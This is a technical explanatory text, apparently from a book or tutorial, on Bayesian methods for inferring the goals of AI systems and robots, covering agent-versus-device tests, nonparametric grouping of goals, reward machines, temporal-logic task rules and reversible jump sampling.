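On the five-by-five board, the robot's moves were right, right, up and down. Whether the goal was corner A or corner B, two moves were good and two were bad at every step, and the robot made three good moves and one bad one. The agent hypothesis therefore gives the moves a probability of $(1/2)^4 \times 3!\,1!/5!$, or 1/320. Under the device hypothesis, the first move is a context of its own, and the four moves have probabilities of 1/4, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/4, which also multiply to 1/320. By this test, the four moves are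 therefore no evidence about whether the robot has a goal.

Uncertainty about the error rate also weakens the case for a change of goal. With α known to be 2, the moves were 2.7 times as probable under the switching hypothesis as under random movement. If the observer instead averages over possible error rates, the ratio falls to 1.2.

Orseau and colleagues tested longer paths. The table gives the negative logarithm of each marginal likelihood, so lower is better, and a difference of 1 corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in marginal likelihood.

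| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Direct route to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Slow route to a balloon, 66 steps where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Change of goal, switching allowed | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Change of goal, switching not allowed | 64.49 | 92.14 |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the direct route, the difference is 6.85, and $e^{6.85}$ is about 940. The two classes have equal prior probability, so the posterior odds are 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The slow route gives higher odds, about 100,000 to 1, despite its many mistakes, because it is long and no simple reflex leads to that balloon. Circling favours a device by hundreds of millions to one. A path along the walls was also classified as a device, but the reported figures for it contradict one another, so the strength of that result is unclear.

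### Allowing the goal to change

In the fourth path, the agent heads for one balloon, turns away before arriving and goes to another. Orseau and colleagues modelled this with a switching prior, which averages over every possible sequence of goals. After $t$ steps, the prior probability that the system changes its goal is $1/(t+1)$, so changes become less likely over time. If an agent keeps the same goal for 100 steps, this averaging lowers the probability given to its behaviour by at most a factor of 101, compared with assuming a fixed goal. Each change of goal lowers the probability by a similar factor, and by a further factor for specifying the new goal. The method takes little computation because it updates only one weight per goal at each step. The formula for averaging over error rates doesn't combine well with switching, so Orseau and colleagues used 50 evenly spaced error rates instead.

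The odds on this path are about $7 \times 10^{14}$ to 1 in favour of an agent if its goal is allowed to switch, but about $10^{12}$ to 1 in favour of a device if it isn't. The path and the class of devices are the same in both calculations. An observer who considers only fixed goals would therefore be nearly certain that a system that changed goals a single time had no goal. Deciding whether a system has an objective requires also deciding which kinds of objective to allow.

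A similar problem arises with the random path, where the posterior probability of a device is 0.92. The observer has compared only agents with devices, and a device is the better of two poor explanations. A hypothesis that gives each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 would score about 138.6, which makes the path some 20 times as probable as the device class does. The device class can represent random movement, but it spreads its prior over every possible set of reflexes and incurs a penalty for that flexibility in each context.

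### What the agents and devices test leaves open

The list has only four goals, so uncertainty about which one the agent is pursuing lowers the marginal likelihood of the agent hypothesis by at most a factor of four. With 400 equally likely goals, if none of the added ones explained the direct route, the marginal likelihood would have been 100 times lower and the odds would have dropped from 940 to about 9. In practice, some of the added goals would lie along the route or just beyond it and partly explain it, so the drop would be smaller. The short list also excludes goals that would suit the other paths. For example, running in circles is poor evidence that an agent wants to reach a balloon, but it is what we would expect from a guard whose goal is to visit four corners in turn, which requires memory.

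The researchers also built the device class by hand, and the results depend on it. Their devices do not take their position on the grid as an input. A device with a separate reflex for every cell could follow the direct route perfectly, though the model comparison would penalise it for an extra set of probabilities at each cell it visited. With a narrower class, more behaviour would look goal-directed. In a gridworld, the previous move and the cell in front are a natural choice of inputs. Language models have no equally obvious choice, so anyone who measures their goal-directedness has to decide which goal-free alternatives to compare against.

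Instead of choosing a set of devices, one could admit every device that a computer program can describe and treat shorter programs as more probable. Orseau and colleagues discuss this version but did not test it. One of these programs is a general planner that can pursue any goal it receives. A device can therefore imitate any agent by adding a description of that planner, and the fixed length of this description limits the evidence for an agent, however long the observer watches. Penalising programs for their running time removes the limit, but everything may then start to look like an agent, because the penalty does not count the time agents spend planning. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a lower prior on complicated goals.

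The experimenters tested the method on one path for each type of behaviour, chosen to illustrate that type. The results show that the method gives sensible answers in clear cases. No test measured how often it would be wrong about a trained system, whose goals nobody wrote down.

### An unknown number of goals

The methods so far fix the number of goals, or at least the list of candidates, in advance. But an observer of an AI system may not know how many goals its behaviour serves. One approach is to sort the observations into groups, each with its own goal, and to infer the number of groups together with the grouping and the goals. This requires a prior over all possible groupings, usually the Chinese restaurant process.

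The name comes from an imagined restaurant with an unlimited number of tables. Customers arrive one at a time, and each either joins an occupied table or starts a new one. Here the customers are observations and the tables are groups. When observation $i$ arrives, and group $j$ already has $n_j$ members, the probabilities are

$$P(\text{join group } j) = \frac{n_j}{i-1+\eta}, \qquad P(\text{start a new group}) = \frac{\eta}{i-1+\eta}$$

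A higher concentration, η, produces more groups. The first observation always starts a group. If η = 1, the second joins that group or starts another, with probability 1/2 each. If the first two are together, the third joins them with probability 2/3 and starts a new group with probability 1/3. If they are apart, the third joins either one or starts a third group, with probability 1/3 for each option. An observation is more likely to join a larger group, but it can always start a new one. The probability of a grouping doesn't depend on the order in which the observations arrive. For example, the grouping that puts the first two observations together and the third alone has probability 1/6, as does the one that puts the first alone and the other two together.

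The number of groups expected under the prior is the sum of each observation's probability of starting a new group. With η = 1, it is about 2.9 for 10 observations and 7.5 for 1,000. With η = 5, it is about 5.8 for 10 and 27 for 1,000. The choice of η is therefore a substantial assumption about how many goals the system has, and that assumption changes with the number of observations. With η = 1, the prior probability that all the observations belong to one group is 1/10 for 10 observations but 1/1,000 for 1,000.

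Michini and How, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012), used this prior to group individual actions by subgoal. In their model, each subgoal is a state with a positive reward, and the system chooses the actions in that subgoal's group Boltzmann-rationally. To save computation, they allowed only states that the system visited as subgoals. This assumes that the system reached every subgoal, so the method cannot detect a goal that the system is still pursuing or that somebody prevented it from reaching.

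One test of the grouping method used a 20-by-20 gridworld where a move went in the intended direction 70 per cent of the time. A simulated demonstrator visited three subgoals in turn, and the method found all three locations. Some actions were hard to assign to a single subgoal because they led towards more than one. In a harder test, the demonstrator went round a circuit of four subgoals and ended where it began. The grouping method again found every subgoal, while three established methods that look for a single reward function never converged on a good explanation of this behaviour. When a single, more complicated reward function had produced the behaviour, the grouping method reproduced the actions about as well as the competing methods. It can therefore still be useful for prediction in such cases, but a good fit with several subgoals doesn't show that the system had several.

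An action's prior probability of belonging to a group depends on the group's size, not on the previous action or where the system is. The method can therefore recover the four stops on a circuit without inferring that they form a circuit, and it gives little guidance about which subgoal applies in an unobserved situation. *Skill Discovery from Multiple Related Demonstrators* (Ranchod, 2017) uses a model in which one skill tends to follow another. It also gives each skill a full reward function, because a single target state cannot express the aim of reaching a flag without crossing a swamp. *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* keeps the subgoals and adds constraints that apply only during part of a task.

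In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (2012), Choi and Kim grouped whole runs instead of single actions. They assumed the reward function stays the same within a run but may differ between runs. In a driving simulation, they used three runs from each of three drivers with different preferences, one of whom liked to collide with other cars. Over ten such data sets, the method found an average of 3.1 or 3.3 groups, depending on the prior for the rewards.

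They then recorded four people playing a Mario video game, three runs each. One player was good at both collecting coins and killing enemies, one went only for coins, one only for enemies, and one ignored both and hurried to the end. The method sorted the twelve runs into five groups. It put one of the coin collector's runs with those of the player who was good at both, and it put one of the enemy killer's runs in a group by itself. The reward function for that extra group was much like the one for the enemy killer's other two runs. Both assigned killing enemies a value of 1.00 and coins a negative value, −0.42 in the extra group and −1.00 in the other. The extra group may reflect a real difference in how the person played that time, or it could equally be spurious.

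Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, give every demonstration its own reward function instead of estimating the number of goals. The reward functions all come from a common distribution, which the observer learns at the same time, so each demonstration helps a little in interpreting the others. Choi and Kim object that this makes no effort to group demonstrations that share a reward function. The objection matters if a system has a few distinct goals. If its priorities shift gradually from one task to the next, there is no definite number of goals to find, and a common distribution seems the better description.

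### Why the count can stay wrong

This prior is known to produce spurious groups. In *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, Miller and Harrison (2013) studied a Dirichlet process mixture, which is the Chinese restaurant process with a probability distribution attached to each group. The data came from one bell curve, and the model's groups were bell curves of the correct width, with only their centres unknown. Miller and Harrison proved that the posterior probability of a single group approaches 0 as the amount of data grows, when it should approach 1. In *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2014), they showed that the posterior also fails to settle on the true number of groups for many other kinds of data, including nearly all discrete kinds.

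The argument rests on comparing a single group of $n$ observations with the same group after one stray has been removed. Under the Chinese restaurant process, moving a particular observation into a group of its own multiplies the prior probability by $\eta/(n-1)$, which is tiny when $n$ is large. But any of the $n$ observations could be the stray, so all these groupings together have $\eta n/(n-1)$ times the prior probability of the single group, and this ratio approaches $\eta$ rather than zero as $n$ grows. The likelihood favours the single group, because the stray is more probable given the other observations than under the prior alone, but this advantage comes from only one observation and does not grow with $n$. The odds between one group and one group with a stray therefore never become overwhelming. The same reasoning applies to two strays, three strays and so on.

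Suppose, for example, that a robot has four possible goals, and every run shows beyond doubt that it was heading for A. Each group draws its goal from the four at random, so each additional group divides the probability of the data by 4, because it too must draw A. This factor is the same for 10 runs as for 1,000, while the number of ways to form additional groups grows with the number of runs. The middle column of the table gives the resulting probability of a single group when η = 1.

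| Runs, all towards A | One group, Chinese restaurant process | One goal, prior on a finite number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.998 |

In this example, the observer can easily correct the count by merging groups with the same goal. All the groups have A as their goal, so only one remains. But Choi and Kim's reward functions consist of continuous numbers, so no two groups will ever match exactly, and someone has to decide whether −0.42 and −1.00 represent the same attitude to coins or different ones.

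*Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2018) addresses this problem by treating the number of groups in the underlying process as finite but unknown and giving it a prior. Each group's share of the data also has a prior. In the right-hand column, one, two, three and four different goals have equal prior probability, and every way of dividing the robot's runs among them is equally likely. A second goal with a sizeable share of the runs would soon have appeared, so each run without one strengthens the evidence against it.

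The two priors differ most in the sizes of the groups they favour. If there are exactly two groups in 1,000 runs, the Chinese restaurant process makes a split into 999 and 1 about 500 times as probable as an even split. The finite prior with equally likely shares makes the uneven split only twice as probable. Because the Chinese restaurant process always favours a few tiny groups, analyses that use it keep finding them.

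Miller and Harrison's result concerns the number of groups. A model with a few extra groups can still predict well, since those groups are usually small or close copies of others, so an observer who only wants forecasts can keep using it. To report that a system has three goals, an observer should use a prior on a finite number of groups, or at least check how large the smallest group is and how much its goal differs from the rest.

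The finite prior converges on the true number of groups only if the model of each group is correct, which is hard to achieve for AI systems. If the data included enough of GPT-OSS-20B's detours to the useless key, a model with Boltzmann-rational groups would add a group for the key under either prior, even if a fault in the planner caused the detours.

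## How can an objective that depends on past events be inferred?

The robot on the five-by-five board moved right twice, up into cell 4 and back down. Suppose cell 4 contains a coffee machine, corner B is an office, and the robot's objective is to bring coffee to the office. Then none of the four moves was a mistake. With α = 2, their probability under this objective is 0.112, about 105 times as high as if the robot's objective were only to reach the office.

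A reward that depends only on the robot's cell cannot express this objective. Under such a reward, the best moves from cell 3 are always the same, but a robot on this errand should go up before it has the coffee and down or right afterwards. Many instructions to AI systems, such as "get approval before deploying code", also depend on past events.

### Adding memory to a reward function

A reward machine is a reward function with a finite memory. At each step it receives a label for what the system has just reached, and a table gives its next memory state and the reward. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, use a coffee-delivery task in which the robot must also keep off the decorations. Three memory states are enough for it:

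| Memory state | Nothing | Coffee machine | Office | Decoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | stay, 0 | has coffee, 0 | stay, 0 | finished, 0 |
| Has coffee | stay, 0 | stay, 0 | finished, 1 | finished, 0 |
| Finished | stay, 0 | stay, 0 | stay, 0 | stay, 0 |

The only reward comes from reaching the office with coffee, and stepping on a decoration ends the task with nothing.

Planning with such a machine requires combining it with the environment. The state of the combined process is a pair $(s, y)$, where $s$ is the robot's cell and $y$ the memory state. If $L(s')$ is the label of the next cell and $\tau$ is the rule in the table for changing memory states, then

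$$P\big((s',y') \mid (s,y),a\big) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } y' = \tau(y, L(s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The environment moves the robot as before, and the new cell's label then determines the new memory state. With three memory states, the 25 cells of the board become 75 joint states, each pairing a cell with a memory state. "In cell 3 without coffee" and "in cell 3 with coffee" are different joint states, and the reward for a move depends only on the present joint state and the cell the robot enters. The environment and memory together are therefore an ordinary Markov decision process, and every action in it has a value Q.

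### Inferring the machine from actions

In Topper and colleagues' setup, the observer sees the environment, the labels and the actions, but not the machine. A list of cells and actions is no longer enough, because the observer also needs to know what happened before each action. Each observation is therefore a triple $(s_i, \lambda_i, a_i)$, where $\lambda_i$ is the sequence of labels the system had encountered by the time it took action $a_i$ in state $s_i$.

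The observer runs this sequence through each candidate machine to find which memory state the machine would be in. After the labels "nothing, nothing, coffee machine", the machine in the table is in "has coffee", while a candidate that ignores coffee would still be in its first state. The same action can therefore be sensible under one candidate and a mistake under another. The observer then calculates the posterior as for an ordinary reward function with a Boltzmann-rational planner, except that the value Q of each action depends on the label sequence as well as the cell.

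Topper and colleagues first tried a prior that treated all machines as equally likely, but found it more useful to favour simple ones. Each entry in the table has a probability of 3/4 of giving zero reward and 3/5 of leaving the memory state unchanged. In each case, the remaining probability is divided equally among the other options. In the coffee machine above, 11 of the 12 entries give no reward and eight leave the memory unchanged. This prior makes that machine about 620 times as probable as it would be if all three-state tables were equally likely.

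Topper and colleagues look for the single most probable machine, because there is no obvious way to average two machines as Ramachandran and Amir's method averages reward functions. They use simulated annealing, a random search that often accepts changes for the worse at first and does so less often as a parameter called the temperature falls. The search starts from a random machine, repeatedly changes some of its entries at random, and keeps or rejects the result each time. Changing one entry at a time left the search stuck on mediocre machines, so each entry has its own chance of changing, which shrinks as the search proceeds. The search excludes machines that never give a reward and machines with memory states they can never enter.

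In standard annealing, the search moves from machine $R_1$ to machine $R_2$ with probability

$$\min\left(1, \left[\frac{P(D \mid R_2)\,P(R_2)}{P(D \mid R_1)\,P(R_1)}\right]^{1/T}\right)$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Topper and colleagues set α to 50, because at low values some machines that fit the data worse looked more plausible than the true one. But a high α makes the likelihoods of even similar machines differ enormously, so the temperature has to be high as well, and a high temperature all but removes the prior. They therefore apply the exponent to the likelihoods alone:

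$$\min\left(1, \left[\frac{P(D \mid R_2)}{P(D \mid R_1)}\right]^{1/T} \frac{P(R_2)}{P(R_1)}\right)$$

Suppose the data favour one machine by a factor of $e^{1000}$, the prior favours another by a factor of ten, and $T$ is 200. Both rules reduce the likelihood ratio to $e^5$, or about 148. The standard rule also reduces the prior's factor of ten to 1.01, while the changed rule keeps it at ten.

The search picks its final answer using the same kind of score, at the lowest temperature it reached. At a temperature of 200, 25,000 actions carry only as much weight relative to the prior as 125 normally would. The winning machine therefore depends on the chosen temperature and may not be the most probable one under the true posterior.

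### Three gridworlds

Topper and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with simulated experts that sometimes made mistakes. In the first task, recharging, the expert has to reach a charging station without touching lava and, if it gets wet, dry off first. The second is coffee delivery, and the third adds a choice between weak coffee, worth 1 at the office, and strong coffee, worth 2. For each task, they ran the search three times, kept the best-scoring machine and trained a learner on it. They then compared the expert's and the learner's average true reward per episode.

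| Task | Episodes × steps | Memory states | Expert's reward | Learner's reward | Error in the inferred machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharging | 1,000 × 25 | 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Rewards recharging while wet |
| Coffee | 100 × 100 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.68 | None |
| Weak or strong coffee | 300 × 100 | 4 | 1.37 | 2.0 | One wrong memory change |

The learner beat the expert on both coffee tasks because it pursued the inferred objective without the expert's mistakes. In the third task, the machine changed to the wrong memory state when a robot carrying strong coffee stepped on a decoration. This error did not change the best behaviour, which avoids decorations anyway.

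The error in the recharging task is more serious because the method missed the requirement to dry off, which makes that objective depend on the past. The learner still earned full reward because its best route did not cross any water. A learner with this machine might recharge while wet if someone moved the water into its path, so equal reward is weak evidence that an observer has found the right objective.

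These data were not sparse, since the experts supplied between 10,000 and 30,000 actions per task. Even so, 25,000 actions were too few to reveal the drying rule because the expert rarely got wet. The method also received the labels, the possible reward values and the correct number of memory states in advance, so it only had to estimate the contents of a table of known size. Topper and colleagues suggest inferring the number of memory states with reversible jump sampling, which can move between tables of different sizes.

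### How many machines there are

A machine with $n$ memory states and $m$ labels has $nm$ entries in its table. Each entry combines one of $n$ next states with one of $G$ reward values, so there are $(nG)^{nm}$ possible tables. With the four labels of the coffee task and two reward values, the numbers are as follows:

| Memory states | Possible tables |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 65,536 |
| 3 | about 2.2 billion |
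| 4 | about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |

Some of these tables are duplicates, because they differ only in the names of their memory states or include states that the machine can never enter. Removing the duplicates leaves about a billion machines with exactly three states. The task with two kinds of coffee has five labels and three reward values, which gives about 4 × 10²¹ four-state tables. Each run of the search tried 10,000 machines, so it could succeed only because the likelihood guided it towards better ones.

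The size of the space also affects the prior. Suppose an observer gives two and three memory states equal prior probability and divides each share evenly among the tables of that size. "Go to the office" needs two states, on the way and finished, while "bring coffee to the office" needs three. The prior then favours the table for the office objective by about 33,000 to 1. The robot's detour to cell 4 favours the coffee objective by only 105 to 1, so it would take three such detours to outweigh the prior. The 33,000 to 1 ratio somewhat overstates the penalty on the coffee objective, because tables that differ only in entries the robot never uses make the same predictions, and their probabilities add up.

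Someone who already knows the stages of a task can avoid the search. In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine* (Zhou and Li, 2022), a person writes the machine's memory states and transitions but leaves some of the numbers blank, and a Bayesian method infers them from a few demonstrations. One task is to find a key, unlock a door, drop the key and pick up an object. This method is useful for designing rewards, but an observer who does not know what an AI system is pursuing cannot write down the stages.

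### Looking for the smallest machine

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) uses logical constraints instead of a posterior. If a system acts differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must have led to different memory states. A robot that goes up from cell 3 before visiting the coffee machine, and down from the same cell afterwards, must have at least two memory states, whatever its rewards are.

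The method collects all such pairs of histories and passes them to a constraint solver, a program that finds a combination of true and false values satisfying a list of logical conditions. Every memory state must also have exactly one next state for each label. The solver first tries one memory state, then two, and so on until some machine satisfies every condition. A standard inverse reinforcement learning method then fills in the rewards. Finding the memory structure therefore doesn't require assuming that the system chooses its actions well, which is an advantage over Topper and colleagues' method when it is unclear how the system plans.

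Shehab and colleagues proved that this works if the observer has an upper bound $u$ on the number of memory states and knows the exact action probabilities after every history of up to $|S|u^2$ labels, where $|S|$ is the number of states in the environment. If the true machine and the inferred one run side by side, they and the environment can be in at most $|S|u^2$ combinations of states. A longer history must repeat a combination, and cutting out the loop gives a shorter history that ends in the same place. Any conflict between the inferred machine and the system's behaviour after a long history would therefore also appear after a short one.

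In practice, much shorter histories can be enough. For a robot that patrols four rooms in a fixed order on a 16-cell grid, the bound is 256 labels, but histories of six labels were enough. The solver found six machines, all of them the true machine with its memory states renamed.

The proof guarantees recovery only up to policy equivalence, meaning that the recovered machine and the true one lead to the same action probabilities after every history possible in the environment. In one of Shehab and colleagues' tests, a robot had to stack blocks in one arrangement and then another, without passing through a forbidden one. Success brought a permanent reward, while the forbidden arrangement brought a small reward and then nothing. After either outcome, the robot's actions no longer affected the reward, so it moved blocks at random. The solver therefore found a machine with three memory states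 where the true one had four, because the robot's behaviour was the same after success and failure. When Shehab and colleagues allowed four states, more than 1,000 machines fitted the same behaviour.

Real observers must estimate probabilities from a limited number of actions. Shehab and colleagues therefore count two histories as different only if a statistical test shows a clear difference in the actions that follow them. If a system always takes one of four possible actions after the first history and another after the second, the test at their 5 per cent threshold requires 13 visits to the same state after each history. If half the probability shifts from one action to another, it requires 51. Some pairs of histories will still be wrongly counted as different, so the solver looks for the machine that violates the fewest conditions.

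For a simpler stacking task without a forbidden arrangement, 1,000 demonstrations of 20 steps left 24 possible machines and 5,000 left four. A million left two, which were both the true machine with different labels. For the task with the forbidden arrangement, 1,000 demonstrations left four machines and a million still left four. The history needed to narrow them down further rarely occurred, because it passed through the part of the task where the robot moved at random.

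A later version of the work adds 200 sequences of 22 steps from real mice in a dark maze with 127 locations. The mice had restricted access to water. Among machines with at most two memory states, the method found a unique one, in which a mouse first seeks water and then explores or goes home. This agrees with earlier studies of the same animals, but the machine predicts the mice's actions poorly. The distance between its action probabilities and the observed ones was 2.66, compared with 2.97 for random movement. A three-state machine did slightly worse, at 2.71. The comparison is rough because the mice never visited most locations, but it gives little reason to trust the details of the machine.

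### Rules about whole histories

Some objectives are easier to state as a rule that a whole run either satisfies or breaks. Temporal logic is a formal language for such rules, with operators such as "always", "at least once" and "since". In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) argue that rules also transfer better than numerical rewards. They inferred rewards for a robot that had to reach a charging station while avoiding lava. The rewards worked on the original grid, but when they removed one charging station, the highest-scoring route went through the lava. The rule "reach a charging station and never touch lava" applies unchanged to any map.

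Their method compares how often the system satisfies a rule with how often random actions would. If the system complies in a share $q$ of $N$ runs, and random actions comply with probability $p$, then the rule's posterior is roughly proportional to

$$\left[\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)^{q}\left(\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right)^{1-q}\right]^{N}$$

provided that $q$ is at least $p$. If all five of a system's runs comply, a rule that random actions satisfy half the time scores $2^5$, or 32. A rule that they satisfy one time in a hundred scores $100^5$, or ten billion.

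The prior treats all rules alike, except that it excludes those the system satisfies less often than chance, so it doesn't penalise length. Adding a condition to a rule can only make it harder to satisfy by accident, so if every run meets the new condition, the longer rule scores at least as well. With no limit on length, the best rule would be "do exactly what these five runs did". Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues built their 930 candidate rules from a grammar that allows only short ones, which prevents this.

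In their test, the robot already knew to recharge and avoid lava, and had to learn the rest from five demonstrations. The method found exactly the missing rule, not to recharge while wet, in about 95 seconds. Topper and colleagues' method failed to find this rule from 25,000 actions in the same gridworld. A person had provided the five demonstrations to convey the rule, which made them more informative, and the method had only 930 candidates to choose from. Topper and colleagues considered a direct comparison on their own tasks impractical, because the other method would have to check trillions of pairs of rules to see whether one implies the other.

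Later work replaces the fixed list with a penalty on description length. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) represents each rule as a machine that accepts or rejects a run. The negative logarithm of a machine's prior probability equals the length of its description, which depends mainly on the number of transitions that change the memory state. The search can then cover an unlimited number of machines, and it identified a task from one or two demonstrations. In the paper's example, the robot accidentally slips into water and detours to a drying tile before heading for the charging station. Without the accident, the run would have contained no evidence about drying.

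*Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) builds rules from three kinds of clause: something must always hold, something must eventually happen, or one thing must happen before another. The inferred rules were more than 90 per cent similar to the true ones, both in simulations and in demonstrations by people setting a dinner table. An extended version, *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021), specifies that the prior includes each possible clause of the first two kinds with probability 0.8. With five such clauses, the prior makes a rule containing all of them about 1,000 times as probable as a rule containing none, so it favours long rules.

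The likelihood also favours them, since it doubles with every clause that a demonstration satisfies. This assumes that random behaviour would satisfy each clause half the time, independently of the others, which is false when the clauses concern order. Suppose that a system visits five places in a single run. The run cannot show whether the order mattered, because the system would have visited them in some order anyway. A rule fixing the full order has ten clauses, one for each pair of places, so its likelihood is $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times that of a rule with no order. But there are only 120 possible orders, so the factor should be 120, which would exactly offset the division of the prior among them. Under one of the priors that Shah and colleagues tested, the odds for the observed order after this run are about 250 to 1, when they should be about 30 to 1. Most of the preference that would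 remain at 30 to 1 comes from the prior, which favours long sequences.

More demonstrations can correct the error if the order of events varies between them. In simulations where the order of five places did not matter, ten or more demonstrations were enough to make the true rule the most probable. The dinner-table data included 71 demonstrations by six people, who had to place the large plate before the small one and the small one before the bowl. Under a prior that favours longer sequences, the most probable rule also required the fork to be placed before the spoon. People had used that order in all but four demonstrations, so the method inferred a requirement from their habit.

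## How can a computer search among hypotheses of different sizes?

Topper and colleagues gave their search the number of memory states in the reward machine. Someone observing an unfamiliar AI system knows neither that number nor how many goals the system has, so their search has to move back and forth between hypotheses with few parameters and hypotheses with many.

If the hypotheses are all the same size, the computer can search them with a simple random walk. At each step, it proposes a random neighbour of its current hypothesis. If the neighbour has a higher posterior probability, the computer always moves there. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the neighbour's posterior probability divided by the current hypothesis's. If each proposal is as likely as its reverse, the walk steps from any hypothesis to any other as often as it steps back. This condition, called detailed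 balance, ensures that in the long run the walk visits each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior probability. The computer doesn't need to calculate $P(D)$, because it cancels in the ratio.

### Why the simple walk fails between sizes

The system that worked with and without grading shows the problem. M1 has one parameter for the system's probability of doing a task properly, and M2 has two. These parameters are continuous, so each value has a probability density rather than a probability. At the best fits, M2's density is 5.15 times M1's.

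If the observer writes the same tendencies as percentages, the uniform prior density of one tendency falls from 1 to 1/100, but the density of a pair falls from 1 to 1/10,000. M2's density is then 0.05 times M1's, so the change of units reverses the comparison. The Bayes factor is still 1.375, because it compares totals over all parameter values. The two densities can't be meaningfully compared because a density over one number is a probability per unit of length, while a density over two is a probability per unit of area.

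### Matching the dimensions

*Reversible jump Markov chain Monte Carlo computation and Bayesian model determination* (Green, 1995) introduced a way to jump between hypotheses of different sizes by padding the smaller one with random numbers. Suppose hypothesis $k$ has parameters $\theta$, and hypothesis $k'$ has $d$ more parameters. To jump from $k$ to $k'$, the computer draws $d$ auxiliary numbers $u$ from a known density $q(u)$, then uses a fixed one-to-one rule to turn $\theta$ and $u$ together into the new parameters $\theta'$. Together, $\theta$ and $u$ contain as many numbers as $\theta'$, a requirement called dimension matching. To jump back, the computer reverses the rule to recover $\theta$ and $u$, then discards $u$.

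Detailed balance determines how often to accept such a jump. Let $\pi$ be the posterior density, $j$ the probability of attempting a jump in a given direction, and $A$ and $A'$ the probabilities of accepting it upwards and downwards. Jumps from a tiny region around $(\theta, u)$ must be as frequent as jumps back:

$$\pi(k,\theta)\, d\theta \; j(k \to k')\; q(u)\, du\; A = \pi(k',\theta')\, d\theta' \; j(k' \to k)\; A'$$

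The rule may stretch the region. If it multiplies volumes by $|J|$, then $d\theta' = |J|\, d\theta\, du$, and the ratio $A/A'$ has to equal

$$r = \frac{\pi(k',\theta')}{\pi(k,\theta)} \times \frac{j(k' \to k)}{j(k \to k')} \times \frac{1}{q(u)} \times |J|$$

The computer can achieve this by accepting upward jumps with probability $\min(1, r)$ and downward jumps with probability $\min(1, 1/r)$. *Reversible Jump Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Fan and Sisson, 2010) gives the same formula and a more general one in which jumps in both directions use random numbers.

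The first factor compares the hypotheses' likelihoods, the prior densities of their parameters and the prior probabilities of their structures. The second corrects for attempting moves in one direction more often than in the other. Dividing by $q(u)$ corrects for drawing some auxiliary numbers more often than others, and $|J|$, the Jacobian, corrects for the stretching. Units no longer matter, because switching to percentages divides the posterior ratio by 100 for each added parameter and multiplies $1/q(u)$ by the same factor.

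### Splitting one reward weight into two

Suppose a robot delivers letters and parcels. One hypothesis gives both the same reward weight $w$, while a larger one gives them separate weights. To jump up, the computer draws $u$ and sets the weights to $w-u$ and $w+u$. The Jacobian is the determinant of the matrix that shows how the two new numbers change with the two old ones:

$$|J| = \left|\det\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\right| = 2$$

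A small square of values of $w$ and $u$ becomes a tilted square with twice the area.

Let every weight have a flat prior from −10 to 10, let $u$ be uniform between −1 and 1, and let the two structures have equal prior probability. The walk is at $w = 2$ and draws $u = 0.5$, which gives weights of 1.5 and 2.5. Suppose these two weights make the robot's behaviour three times as probable as $w = 2$ does.

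| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 3 |
| Prior density of the extra weight | 1/20 |
| Attempts down and up, equally frequent | 1 |
| $1/q(u)$ | 2 |
| Jacobian | 2 |
| Product, $r$ | 0.6 |

The computer accepts this jump with probability 0.6. For the reverse jump, it recovers $w = 2$ as the average of 1.5 and 2.5, and $u = 0.5$ as half their difference. The reverse Jacobian is 1/2 and the whole ratio is 1/0.6, which is above 1, so the computer always accepts this jump. Because $u$ is never larger than 1, weights more than 2 apart can't merge until ordinary moves within the larger hypothesis bring them closer.

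If a programmer forgot the Jacobian, the search would appear to run normally but give half the correct odds for separate weights. The penalty for flexibility comes from the 1/20.

Once the sampler has run for long enough, the share of time it has spent in each hypothesis estimates that hypothesis's posterior probability. We can test the program on the ten graded and ungraded runs, for which a correct sampler with even prior odds must spend 58 per cent of its time in M2.

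### Adding a memory state to a reward machine

The entries of a reward machine are discrete, so each table has a probability instead of a density. There is no volume to stretch, and no Jacobian arises. For a jump from machine $R$ to machine $R'$,

$$r = \frac{P(D \mid R')}{P(D \mid R)} \times \frac{P(R')}{P(R)} \times \frac{q(R' \to R)}{q(R \to R')}$$

where $q$ is the probability of proposing exactly that change, including every random choice involved. Each addition still needs a deletion that exactly undoes it.

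In one possible design, the computer adds a memory state by redirecting one randomly chosen entry to the new state and filling the new state's row at random. It also gives the new state a random number other than 1, which belongs to the starting state. To delete a state, the computer picks one other than the starting state. If exactly one entry in the other rows leads to that state, the computer redirects the entry to a random remaining state and removes the deleted state's row. Otherwise it does nothing.

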